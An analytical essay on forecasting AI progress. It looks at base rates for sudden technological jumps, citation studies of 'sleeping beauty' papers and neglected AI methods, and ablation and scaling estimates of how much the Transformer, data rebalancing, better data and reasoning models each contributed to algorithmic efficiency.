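Ships and bombs may be poor comparisons for AI, which is software. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family consists of exact methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. An algorithm counted as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem.

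One of the problems is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest total. The first method, from 1977, needed a number of steps proportional to n³ for a list of n numbers. By 1982, researchers had reduced this to n², then n log n, and finally n. For a list of a million numbers, the change from n³ to n² alone made the search a million times faster. No further improvement of this kind is possible, because a program has to read every number at least once.

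Researchers improved the average algorithm family only 1.44 times after its first algorithm. Nearly half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved by an average of more than 1,000 percent a year. For problems with a million items, the median family improved by 15 percent a year. Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth progress of computer chips with the "large, but infrequent" improvements in algorithms. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the families already known, or about 4 percent of them a year, and the rate fell in later decades.

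The size of an improvement also depends on the size of the problem. Algorithms for finding the item most similar to a given one improved by a factor of 15 with a hundred items and about four million with a hundred million. Gains from algorithms can therefore depend on scale in the same way as gains from methods for training AI.

These findings are weaker evidence about deep learning than they look. The definition leaves out approximate methods, which excludes nearly all of machine learning. It also excludes any change that speeds up an algorithm without changing its number of steps, such as moving it to a graphics chip, which was essential to AlexNet. Because it omits small practical refinements too, the remaining progress will look more like a series of jumps.

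Christiano, by contrast, thinks large jumps are rare even in problems that few people work on, such as finding the best arrangement among a huge number of possibilities. In his view, researchers usually find a fairly good algorithm quickly and then improve it slowly. He guessed that about 10 percent of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps, though he said he didn't know the area deeply.

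He could be right, and so could Sherry and Thompson. His exceptions include a new algorithm that beats an old one in the worst case when the old one already worked well in practice. Sherry and Thompson would record that as a large improvement, but users might hardly notice it. His 10 percent is also not far from AI Impacts' figure for large robust jumps, which is 16 percent on a logarithmic scale. AI Impacts picked its trends because they might contain such jumps.

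### Which base rate to use

These sources support several base rates, and a forecaster who swaps one for another can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

| Source | Unit | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Per trend, over its recorded history | 32% had a robust jump of over a century |
| AI Impacts | Per trend, per year | About 0.1% |
| Sempere | Per technology, over its history | 24% had a big jump; perhaps 8% by AI Impacts' standard |
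| Sempere | Per year, for technologies that jump at all | About 1% |
| Sherry and Thompson | Per algorithm family, over its history | 14% improved enormously, nearly half hardly at all |
| Sherry and Thompson | Per algorithm family, per year in the 1970s | About 4% had an improvement of any size that met the definition |

At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a large robust jump within a decade is about 1 percent. Sempere thought AI was more likely to jump than most technologies and suggested a 30 percent chance that it ever would, with a yearly chance of about 2 percent if so. Together, these give a 5 to 6 percent chance within a decade. Sempere admitted that the adjustment for AI had no principled basis. A jump at one particular moment, such as the arrival of AGI, is also less likely than a jump at some point in the field's history.

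Deep learning wouldn't have counted towards AI Impacts' rates, because AlexNet's jump was well under ten years. Estimating how often to expect another AlexNet requires a base rate for jumps of three to six years, and none of these sources provides one. The nearest comparison within AI is computer chess, where AI Impacts tracked the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018. Progress was so smooth that Grace singled out a 2008 result for being four years ahead of the trend.

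## How often neglected research later proves important

People who expect a sudden jump from a neglected idea can cite neural networks. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), mainstream machine learning researchers didn't take them seriously for nearly 30 years, from the 1980s to the 2010s. But to estimate how often neglected ideas prove important, a forecaster also needs to know how many of the ideas researchers ignored in those years never did.

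### Two shares that people confuse

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field neglected 10,000 ideas, and three of them later became breakthroughs, out of five in the whole field. Neglected ideas then led to 60 percent of the breakthroughs, but only 0.03 percent of neglected ideas became breakthroughs.

In this example, a neglected idea has about a one in 3,300 chance of later proving important. People often quote a figure like the 60 percent as if it were that chance.

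Even if each neglected idea has only a tiny chance of revival, a revival somewhere in the field can still be likely because there are so many ideas. Steven Byrnes's forecast requires only that some powerful method turn up. The 0.03 percent figure matters for deciding whether to fund a particular neglected idea, but forecasting AI requires multiplying it by the number of neglected ideas and knowing how many years the successes took to appear.

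### Counting late recognition

Citation records come closest to measuring how often neglected research later proves important. Researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it is hardly cited for years and then heavily cited. Van Raan's *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004) reports the first extensive count, which covered about 20 million articles published since 1980 and excluded self-citations. Of roughly a million articles from 1988, 48 averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received more than 20 over the next four. Most of the 48 received only six or seven a year during those four years. By van Raan's formula, doubling the required number of later citations makes such papers about a hundred times rarer.

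In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) looked for papers that were rarely cited for five years and then highly cited over the next fifteen. They found 60 among 450,000 papers from 1980, or 1.3 in 10,000. They concluded that other scientists cite nearly all significant research within three to five years.

Both studies measured recoveries as a share of all papers, including those that succeeded at once, so neither shows what share of neglected papers recovered. A later paper, *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015), measured that share by taking papers from 1980 to 1994 that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and counting how many averaged at least five a year over the next ten.

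| Field | Little-cited papers | Later reached five citations a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 1,035,533 | 389 | 0.038% |
| Chemistry | 1,168,181 | 265 | 0.023% |
| Engineering and computer science | 1,155,532 | 367 | 0.032% |

These shares happen to be close to the invented one. Five citations a year is also a very modest success. Of the roughly one million little-cited physics papers, 41 reached ten citations a year, seven reached twenty and none reached fifty.

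These odds are for an average neglected paper, and many papers go uncited because they have little to offer. A method that experts respected but couldn't run on the computers of the day should have better odds, though citation counts can't show how much better. At the other extreme are papers with no citations in their first ten years. *On the citation lifecycle of papers with delayed recognition* reports that the vast majority of these decline right after their first citation, which is often their only one.

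Estimates of the share of important work that was neglected at first are far higher. *Sleeping beauties in genius work* (Li and Shi, 2016) searched 21,438 papers by Nobel laureates for those whose citations grew exponentially over a long period, such as 50 years. Of the 25 it found, ten (40 percent) were sleeping beauties by van Raan's criteria. But a search for papers whose citations grew for decades will favor papers that started slowly.

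*Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 733,648 physics records from 1892 to 2011 and found long delays in recognition for 33 percent of highly cited papers. Its conclusion says "most", which contradicts that figure. Papers that combined sources in unusual ways, which the study counted as novel, made up 59 percent of those with long delays and 38 percent of those that scientists recognized at once.

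So between a third and two fifths of important papers may have had a slow start, while only about one neglected paper in 3,000 recovers even modestly. Both can be true because neglected papers vastly outnumber important ones.

### The beauty coefficient

Tao and colleagues measured delay with a formula from *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015). Ke and colleagues designed the formula to avoid fixed cutoffs such as "ten years" or "five citations", and applied it to 22 million papers covering more than a century.

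The formula compares a paper's actual citations with a straight line that runs from its citations in the year of publication to those in its best year. For each year up to the peak, it takes the gap between the line and the actual number, divides the gap by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), and adds up the results. If c is the number of citations in year t, L is the height of the line in that year, and m is the year of the peak, the beauty coefficient is

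B = sum of (L − c) / max(1, c), for t = 0 to m

Suppose a paper receives 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and then 20 citations in successive years. The line rises by four a year.

| Year | Line | Actual citations | Gap | Gap divided by citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient is 19. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score 0, and one with no citations before the same peak would score 40. The highest score Ke and colleagues found was 11,600, for a 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption (how dissolved substances stick to surfaces) whose citations began to rise sharply in 2002.

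"Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science" found no natural boundary between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, which go largely unnoticed for years before being widely cited. On its measure of delayed recognition, most papers score low and a few score extremely high, with every value in between, so it concluded that delayed recognition isn't exceptional. Glänzel and Garfield called it rare, but much of that disagreement is about how long and how completely a paper must be neglected to count.

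Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, raised the possibility that random variation in citations alone would produce these papers. Ke and colleagues later tested one version of this by shuffling the citations among physics papers so that no paper cited a later one. The highest score after shuffling was 30, whereas one real physics paper scored 1,722, so simple chance doesn't explain the extreme cases.

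The coefficient rises with a paper's peak citations as well as with its delay, and this weakness affects the findings of Tao and colleagues. If two papers go uncited for years and peak in year five, one at 20 citations and the other at 200, they have waited equally long but score 40 and 400. Part of the link between high impact and long delay may therefore come from the formula.

### Why late citations aren't jumps in performance

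A paper can be cited for reasons that have nothing to do with a sudden improvement in results. One of the top fifteen papers in the study by Ke and colleagues is Karl Pearson's 1901 account of what is now principal component analysis, a way of summarizing many measurements with a few. Citations to the paper took off in 2002, but the method hadn't been neglected until then. Harold Hotelling had developed it independently in 1933, and statisticians had used it for decades.

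A 1977 paper describing the friendships within a small social group also succeeded late. Almost thirty years later, researchers began using its data as a standard test for programs that find communities in networks, which made the paper famous but did not improve any program.

Late recognition also tends to come from outside a paper's own field. About 80 percent of the thousand highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. An old result may have become useful to a field that didn't exist when it appeared.

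Citation counts can also miss the kind of neglect that matters most in AI, because researchers can stop working on a method while still citing it. Banks were using Yann LeCun's convolutional networks in the 1990s, so people knew about them. But *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how neural networks lost favor by the early 2000s because training them was slow and took a lot of trial and error.

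### AI methods that came back

AlexNet revived convolutional networks 23 years after LeCun's 1989 network. Performance jumped by the equivalent of a few years of earlier progress, then kept improving rapidly.

Diffusion models, which generate pictures, were neglected for a much shorter time. Developers add random noise to images and train a network to remove it step by step, so that the network can turn pure noise into a new picture. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the method in 2015, but it attracted little attention until Jonathan Ho and colleagues got excellent results with it in 2020. Ho's team scored 3.2 on a common measure of image quality, where lower is better, while a closely related method had scored about 25 on the same set of small images in 2019.

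That was a huge gain for diffusion models, but not for image generation as a whole, because the best rival systems already scored about as well. Diffusion models overtook those rivals on larger and more varied pictures in 2021, and popular image generators followed in 2022. Across all methods, the best available results climbed over two or three years.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks and a component that chooses a few of them for each input, so it can hold far more weights without doing much more calculation per word. Robert Jacobs and colleagues introduced the idea in 1991. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google used it in very large language networks in 2017, 26 years later. In 2021 another Google team reported that such a model trained up to seven times as fast as a comparable ordinary one. Many developers of openly available models began using the idea only in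 late 2023. The gain came gradually, as engineers learned to train these models reliably and spread them across many chips.

### The methods that stayed minor

A success rate for neglected research also has to include the methods that didn't regain their prominence. Koch and Peterson trace a series of fashions in machine learning. Support vector machines, which separate categories by the widest possible margin, came to dominate much of the field in the mid-1990s, and Bayesian models that grow more complex as data accumulate became serious competitors in the 2000s. Both became relatively less important after 2013, although data scientists still use them where deep learning is impractical.

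Geoffrey Hinton helped develop Boltzmann machines, networks whose units switch on and off partly at random, in the 1980s. *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of the physicist John Hopfield, credits Hopfield's and Hinton's early work with starting the developments that led to modern AI, but says that developers now train networks by very different methods. Capsules, which Hinton put forward in 2017 as a candidate for the next advance, haven't displaced the standard designs.

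| Method | Introduced or prominent | Revival | What happened to performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012 | Jump, then rapid climb |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020 | Level with the best rivals, then ahead |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1991 | 2017 | Gradual gains |
| Boltzmann machines | 1980s | None so far | Influential, but little used in leading systems |
| Support vector machines | 1990s | None so far | Still useful on smaller problems |
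| Flexible Bayesian models | 2000s | None so far | Still useful on smaller problems |
| Capsules | 2017 | None so far | Little effect on leading systems |

The table's three successes in seven are not a reliable success rate, because it includes only methods prominent enough to be remembered and omits thousands that were forgotten. The methods counted as failures may also still succeed. A similar list from 2005 would have put convolutional networks among the methods that had stayed minor, and *Moving boundaries* reports considerable interest in newer versions of Hopfield's 1980s network.

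The three revivals are more useful as evidence about how quickly performance improves. Only convolutional networks clearly pushed the best results in their field well above the earlier trend when they returned. Three cases are too few to give a rate, but they show that a neglected method can return without a sudden jump in performance, so evidence of a revival is not enough to forecast a jump.

### Whether fewer ideas now go untested

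Experiments have become much cheaper, the field has far more researchers, and AI agents now do some of the work. These changes should leave fewer promising ideas untried, unless researchers produce new ideas faster than they can test them.

The older citation data show no such decline. In his 2015 study, van Raan considered the argument that easier access to papers would make sleeping beauties rarer, but found that the number in physics rose from 15 to 20 a year in the early 1980s to 30 to 45 in the early 1990s, while the number of physics papers grew by only 57 percent between 1980 and 1994. The numbers in engineering and computer science rose faster still. The trends were statistically weak, however, and a growing literature supplies more citations, which makes it easier for a paper to reach five citations a year but harder to stay below one. The data also end long before deep learning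 became dominant.

Koch and Peterson argue that AI research has since become a monoculture, concentrating on building ever-larger deep learning models at the expense of other approaches. They estimated the number of papers published on different methods from 1993 to 2018, and interviewed people in universities, companies and government. Work on deep learning increased sharply in 2013, while work on the alternatives stayed about level.

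Part of their explanation is the field's reliance on benchmarks. If a paper needs a record score to count as important, the safest course is to improve the current best method slightly. Large companies had another reason to stick with the current approach, since more data and computing reliably improved the results. A scientist at Apple told them this was "the path of least resistance", whereas an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. François Chollet expected researchers to develop new directions once progress with the current approach stalled, much as Scott Alexander does.

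But a falling share of research doesn't mean that fewer people are testing alternatives. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 600 of them on methods other than deep learning. If the field grows to 10,000 papers a year and still publishes 600 on alternatives, their share drops from 60 percent to 6, but researchers do as much work on them as before, with better computers. Koch and Peterson found that output on alternatives stayed level, which is closer to this example than to abandonment. The field's growth went to deep learning, including most of the money for large experiments.

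That loss matters most for methods that look good only at large scale. Diffusion models and mixture-of-experts both advanced between 2017 and 2021, when the field was already devoted to deep learning, though Koch and Peterson write that there were essentially no major innovations in network design in that period. Both could use the field's existing chips, software and training methods, so a team could try them without starting from nothing. A brainlike learning method of the kind Byrnes expects might fit none of these, so the field's concentration on deep learning could delay tests of it even while speeding up tests of compatible ideas.

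## Whether successive advances bring equal multiples

Language-model developers have adopted dozens of new methods since 2012, but when researchers measured the methods individually, they traced most of the gain to one change, from the LSTM to the Transformer. The best-known estimate of the methods' combined effect is a smooth curve, so forecasters may wrongly picture regular steps of equal size.

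### The smooth estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Later papers often give the starting year as 2012, when the data begin. Three equal gains of about 28-fold would produce that total, as would four of about 12-fold.

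Ho and colleagues started with 231 language models and their results on standard collections of text. They measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts the loss L from the number of weights N and the amount of training data D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

The other letters are constants. To represent better methods, the researchers let each weight and each word of data count for a fixed percentage more each year. If data efficiency has doubled since the starting year, for example, a billion words now improve a model as much as two billion did then. The researchers then find the constants and yearly rates that best match the models' actual losses.

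Because this equation allows only a constant rate, it would produce a smooth curve even if progress had come in a few large jumps. When the researchers allowed the rate to change once, they found a pronounced difference only around 2017, the year of the Transformer, and they didn't consider it strong evidence of a speed-up. They also call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, since their data don't show even a 10,000-fold gain.

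*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more basic problem. The equation treats all laboratories as having equally good methods in any given year, but some have better methods, and this may affect how much data they use. Suppose the best laboratories can get good results with modest amounts of data, while the others use more to make up for weaker methods. Models trained on more data then perform little better than the rest, so the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates the effect of improvements in method over time. If the best laboratories also use the most data, the error is reversed.

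Controlled experiments found an exponent for data, β, of about 0.37, but the fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that the estimate is about nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and the 22,000-fold gain would be only about threefold. But the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

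Anson Ho later conceded in an overview for Epoch AI that the objection could be devastating. He still thought efficiency was probably improving severalfold each year, because different ways of estimating it point to rapid progress.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the performance target chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed to classify 60 percent of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88 percent halved every 0.7 months, eleven times as fast.

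### Testing the methods one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to look for the advances behind the 22,000-fold figure. They removed or replaced individual parts of a small Transformer with 3.6 million weights, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change to the small Transformer | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
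| A training procedure that sets a separate step size for each weight | 1.67 |
| A better way of encoding the order of the words | 1.44 |
| A different formula for each unit's output | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for shrinking the training steps | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a similar experiment at the University of Chicago with a 165-million-weight model. Three improvements that help at any scale together raised efficiency about 3.5 times.

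The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by reversing four improvements that came after the original design. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times. Starting from the LSTM, the combined gain was 7.9 times instead of the predicted 21.7.

They explain this by imagining a modern car with the engine of a Model T, Ford's 1908 car. It might run worse than a real Model T because the old engine doesn't suit the newer parts, so judging the modern engine by this test would overrate it. Similarly, removing one part from a modern Transformer can hurt performance more than the part's invention originally helped it.

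The size of the overlap depends partly on how the researchers measure it. When they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the modern Transformer's advantage over the retro one was a factor of 2.7. By either measure, a method's multiple depends on what the developer already uses.

### How the Transformer's advantage grows

To test whether the gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 20–30 million weights. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute.

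Even a perfect model can't predict every word, so some loss always remains. The researchers set this minimum at 1.9 and studied the rest, the reducible loss R. For training compute C, their curves have the form

R = A × C^(−α)

A larger α means extra compute helps more. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With ten times as much compute, the Transformer's reducible loss falls by about 19 percent and the LSTM's by about 14 percent.

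Because of that small difference, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the Transformer but about 31,000 times as much with the LSTM. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain therefore grows about eighteenfold each time developers halve that loss, even if neither design changes.

At a reducible loss of 3.4, the Transformer's gain was 7.9. At 2.5, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29. Extending the curves to the amounts of compute used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77. By contrast, α for the retro Transformer was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so the later refinements seem to give roughly the same gain at every scale.

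Other estimates of the Transformer's gain are lower.

| Source | Transformer's gain over earlier designs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 7.2 (range 3.3 to 45.7) | Fit to published models |
| Josephson | 10 to 50 at large scale | Review of earlier work |
| Gundlach and colleagues | About 77 at 2017 scale | Small experiments, extrapolated |

Part of the gap comes from how Ho and colleagues set up their fit. They assumed that switching to a Transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, so the estimated advantage can grow only slightly with scale. It rises from 6.6 at 10^22 operations to 7.2 at 10^25.

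### One large step and several small ones

Gundlach and colleagues then reconstructed the total gain at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for the training compute of notable models in 2023. Besides the Transformer and its refinements, they included two advances they hadn't tested directly. These were the mixture-of-experts design, for which they took a gain of 2 from earlier studies, and a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data.

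In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. A DeepMind team found in 2022 that model size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. This correction is often called Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it.

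The gain from this correction also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.7 at the 2023 level and 18 at 10^24. These figures assume that developers would otherwise have followed the 2020 rule exactly, and nobody knows how many did.

| Advance | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale | Gain if all three were equal |
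|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% | 15 |
| Rebalancing data and model size | 3.7 | 16% | 15 |
| Everything else | About 2.6 | 12% | 15 |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% | About 3,360 |

The Transformer's gain is 95 times the gain from rebalancing and more than twenty times an equal share. "Everything else" combines mixture-of-experts with several refinements that together added only about 30 percent.

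The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, improvements the researchers didn't test, or errors in either estimate could account for the difference. Even a close match wouldn't have proved much, because Whitfill's objection applies to the 22,000 figure itself.

A developer with a small budget would have seen much less progress. At 10^16 operations, the total gain was about twentyfold, less than the improvement in computer hardware over a similar period. Only developers whose training compute had grown enormously could get the 3,360-fold gain.

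### Two growth rates for the same models

Because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that keep the same design but use more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year. If mixture-of-experts always doubles the efficiency of a dense Transformer, which uses all its weights for every word, the growth rate relative to that baseline is zero.

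The table starts the comparison with the LSTM at an arbitrary gain of 100.

| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 433 | 2 |

In this example, researchers invent nothing after year 0, yet the gain over the LSTM grows 63 percent a year, or tenfold about every 4.7 years. A forecaster looking only at that column might infer that researchers were making a tenfold breakthrough about every five years.

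The zero in the other comparison is probably too low. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at Ant Group and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts also grows with compute. They predicted that a well-chosen design would give a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion weights per word and a dense model with 6.1 billion weights on the same data. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. Forethought cites another study's estimate of a twentyfold gain at only 10^20 operations, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

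Growth measured against a dense Transformer would then be positive, though probably much slower than against an LSTM. Replacing the gain of 2 with 7 would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360 to about 12,000, but the Transformer would still be by far the largest step. A gain of 7 is also generous for 2023, because some of it comes from design choices that became common later.

### How much the small experiments can support

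The main weakness of the 3,360-fold estimate is that it describes models at a far larger scale than the experiments. The final training runs took three days on eight graphics chips. Epoch AI points out that the researchers extrapolated their results by a factor of about 100,000, and that the relationship with scale could change over that range.

Small errors in the exponents therefore change the total gain a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25 percent in either direction. When they required the curves to match the losses measured at 10^16 operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that requirement, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

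If only the Transformer's share changed, its gain would be about 50 with a total of 485, still more than ten times the gain from rebalancing. With a total of 17, its gain would be only about 1.8, and the three steps would be nearly equal. But the experiments rule that case out, because they already measured an advantage of 29 for the Transformer. The exact size of the Transformer's gain is very uncertain, but the conclusion that it is the largest of the three doesn't depend on a long extrapolation.

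The LSTM may have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and much less time on large LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, although Gundlach and colleagues tried LSTMs with two layers and found that they performed worse than those with one. But they trained on passages of only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Transformers may have a bigger advantage on long texts.

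Loss also doesn't capture the value of training a chatbot to follow instructions, or of faster software that performs the same number of operations in less time. Some changes that look minor in the ablations also make training more stable, which matters a lot when a failed run would waste months of computing.

### Gains from better data

These comparisons leave out much of the work that AI companies do on data. Epoch AI notes that tenfold efficiency gains each year would imply a millionfold improvement between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, yet the two designs aren't very different. Better data might account for some of the improvement.

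The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks data accounts for most of the improvement in AI models. His example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 even though he considers their designs practically identical. Qwen3's developers used much more data, including large amounts of artificial text aimed at the skills that tests measure. Millidge suggested testing this by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

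An experiment published in September 2026 did this on a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one openly published model recipe (the network's design and training settings, but not the data) and one public collection of text. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave a gain of 3.7. All of the recipes were for Transformers, so the comparison excludes the switch to Transformers, which dominates the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues.

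Performance improved unevenly from year to year and sometimes fell. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored much worse than models trained on the older collection of web pages. One newer recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget. Neither result shows that the newer version was worse in general, since the tests put little weight on legal or medical knowledge and the scores were noisy. But a forecaster using these tests would have recorded some steps as losses.

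The two kinds of gain didn't fully multiply either. The researchers report a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give about 44-fold. They found that test scores were mostly the sum of separate effects from data and recipe, but that doesn't mean the compute-equivalent gains should multiply.

The results might look different in larger models. Small models benefit from carefully selected text because they can't learn much, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering data becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. In contrast, small experiments understate the benefit of many changes to the recipes, because those changes were meant to make very large training runs possible, which a small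 experiment can't show. The researchers also tuned only some of the training settings and didn't study artificial data or material written by paid experts.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes offers a rough check on the importance of data. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat reached similar performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8, cheaper hardware 6, better learning methods 5, and fitting the software to the hardware 2.5. Because he chose these factors to multiply to 600, they show only that a fall in cost this large could come from several unrelated sources, without any single breakthrough of that size.

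### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, the most important recent advance, are hard to place on the same scale because they use extra computation when they answer as well as when they train. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, with plausible values from 1 to 100.

To get this figure, the researchers plotted test scores against training compute for OpenAI's ordinary language models and fitted an S-shaped curve. They then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much. They found a similar range for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training.

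The gain from reasoning depended heavily on the task. For one version of Claude, it was four times as large on a mathematics competition as on the science questions. On about a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI examined, reasoning brought essentially no improvement.

The gain also required more computation when the model was used, which training compute doesn't include. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasoned at length, and versions allowed to reason longer tended to gain more. By Epoch AI's rough calculation, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally.

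This estimate of 10 for reasoning can't be soundly compared with the estimates for the Transformer, because the reasoning figure measures how well a model answers test questions and the Transformer figures measure how well it predicts text. Comparing it with the 7.2 that Ho and colleagues found would make the two advances look about the same size, while using the estimate of 77 from Gundlach and colleagues would make the Transformer look almost eight times as large.

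It also isn't clear whether the gain from reasoning training depends on a model's scale. Forethought suspects it does, because a model has to get some answers right before it can learn from rewards, and small models seem to stop improving sooner. If so, the tenfold gain applies to models of 2024's scale, and larger models may have benefited more.

### Amodei's multipliers

Leading laboratories don't publish most of their methods, so outsiders also have to rely on what insiders report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every leading AI company regularly finds new "compute multipliers". He described small ones of about 1.2x as frequent, medium ones of about 2x as occasional, and very large ones of about 10x as coming "every once in a while".

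He guessed that training efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would equal about 20 months of ordinary progress. One twofold gain and four gains of 1.2 times would be enough to produce a year's improvement, since 2 × 1.2^4 is about 4.1, so even very fast progress doesn't require a breakthrough in a typical year.

Byrnes doubts the fourfold annual figure. Over seven years it would compound to about 16,000-fold, far more than he thinks better methods can explain, and he suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company buys more chips but, because they are hard to connect, uses only 40 percent of their capacity instead of 60. Its engineers then restore the figure to 60 percent, making training 1.5 times as efficient. Someone outside the company would see only that it has more chips and uses them as well as before, so counting both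 the chips and the repair would exaggerate progress. However, Amodei has far more experience training language models than Byrnes does.

Amodei's account doesn't describe equal steps, since his multipliers run from 1.2 to 10. If only multipliers of at least 5 counted as breakthroughs, those left would all be about 10, and the steps would look equal. That similarity would come from his rounding and the choice of threshold, and the many smaller improvements would still account for much of the progress.

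Amodei also describes reasoning as a change in what companies were scaling up, rather than as a multiplier. It added a new stage of training, on which they had so far spent very little. Early spending on that stage brought very large gains, but he didn't expect later gains to cost so little. On this view, the multiple from a new paradigm depends on how far developers have already scaled it.

### Which versions of the claim survive

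No single multiple fits the advances researchers have measured. Even in the smallest models, switching from the LSTM to the retro Transformer brought a gain of about 6x, while four later refinements together brought 1.33x. The difference was much greater at larger scales, and the multiples for the most important advances kept changing as compute budgets grew.

A weaker version of the claim might still be true, that the very largest advances are roughly equal when they first appear, even if their multiples later differ. With a threshold of 5, the Transformer and reasoning models would qualify, and the rebalancing of data and model size probably wouldn't. Estimates for the Transformer in its early years run from about 3 to 77, and those for reasoning models from 1 to 100. The two advances could therefore be equal, or one could be many times larger than the other.

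Someone who extrapolates only the total trend doesn't have to assume that each advance brings an equal multiple, but does have to assume that compute will keep growing, because so much of the past gain depended on scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows why with an extreme example. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute, so better methods always help. In the example, capability instead equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing unless T also rises. Real methods aren't that dependent on scale, since some of the refinements helped even in tiny models. But if compute stopped growing, the measured gains from the Transformer would stop growing too.

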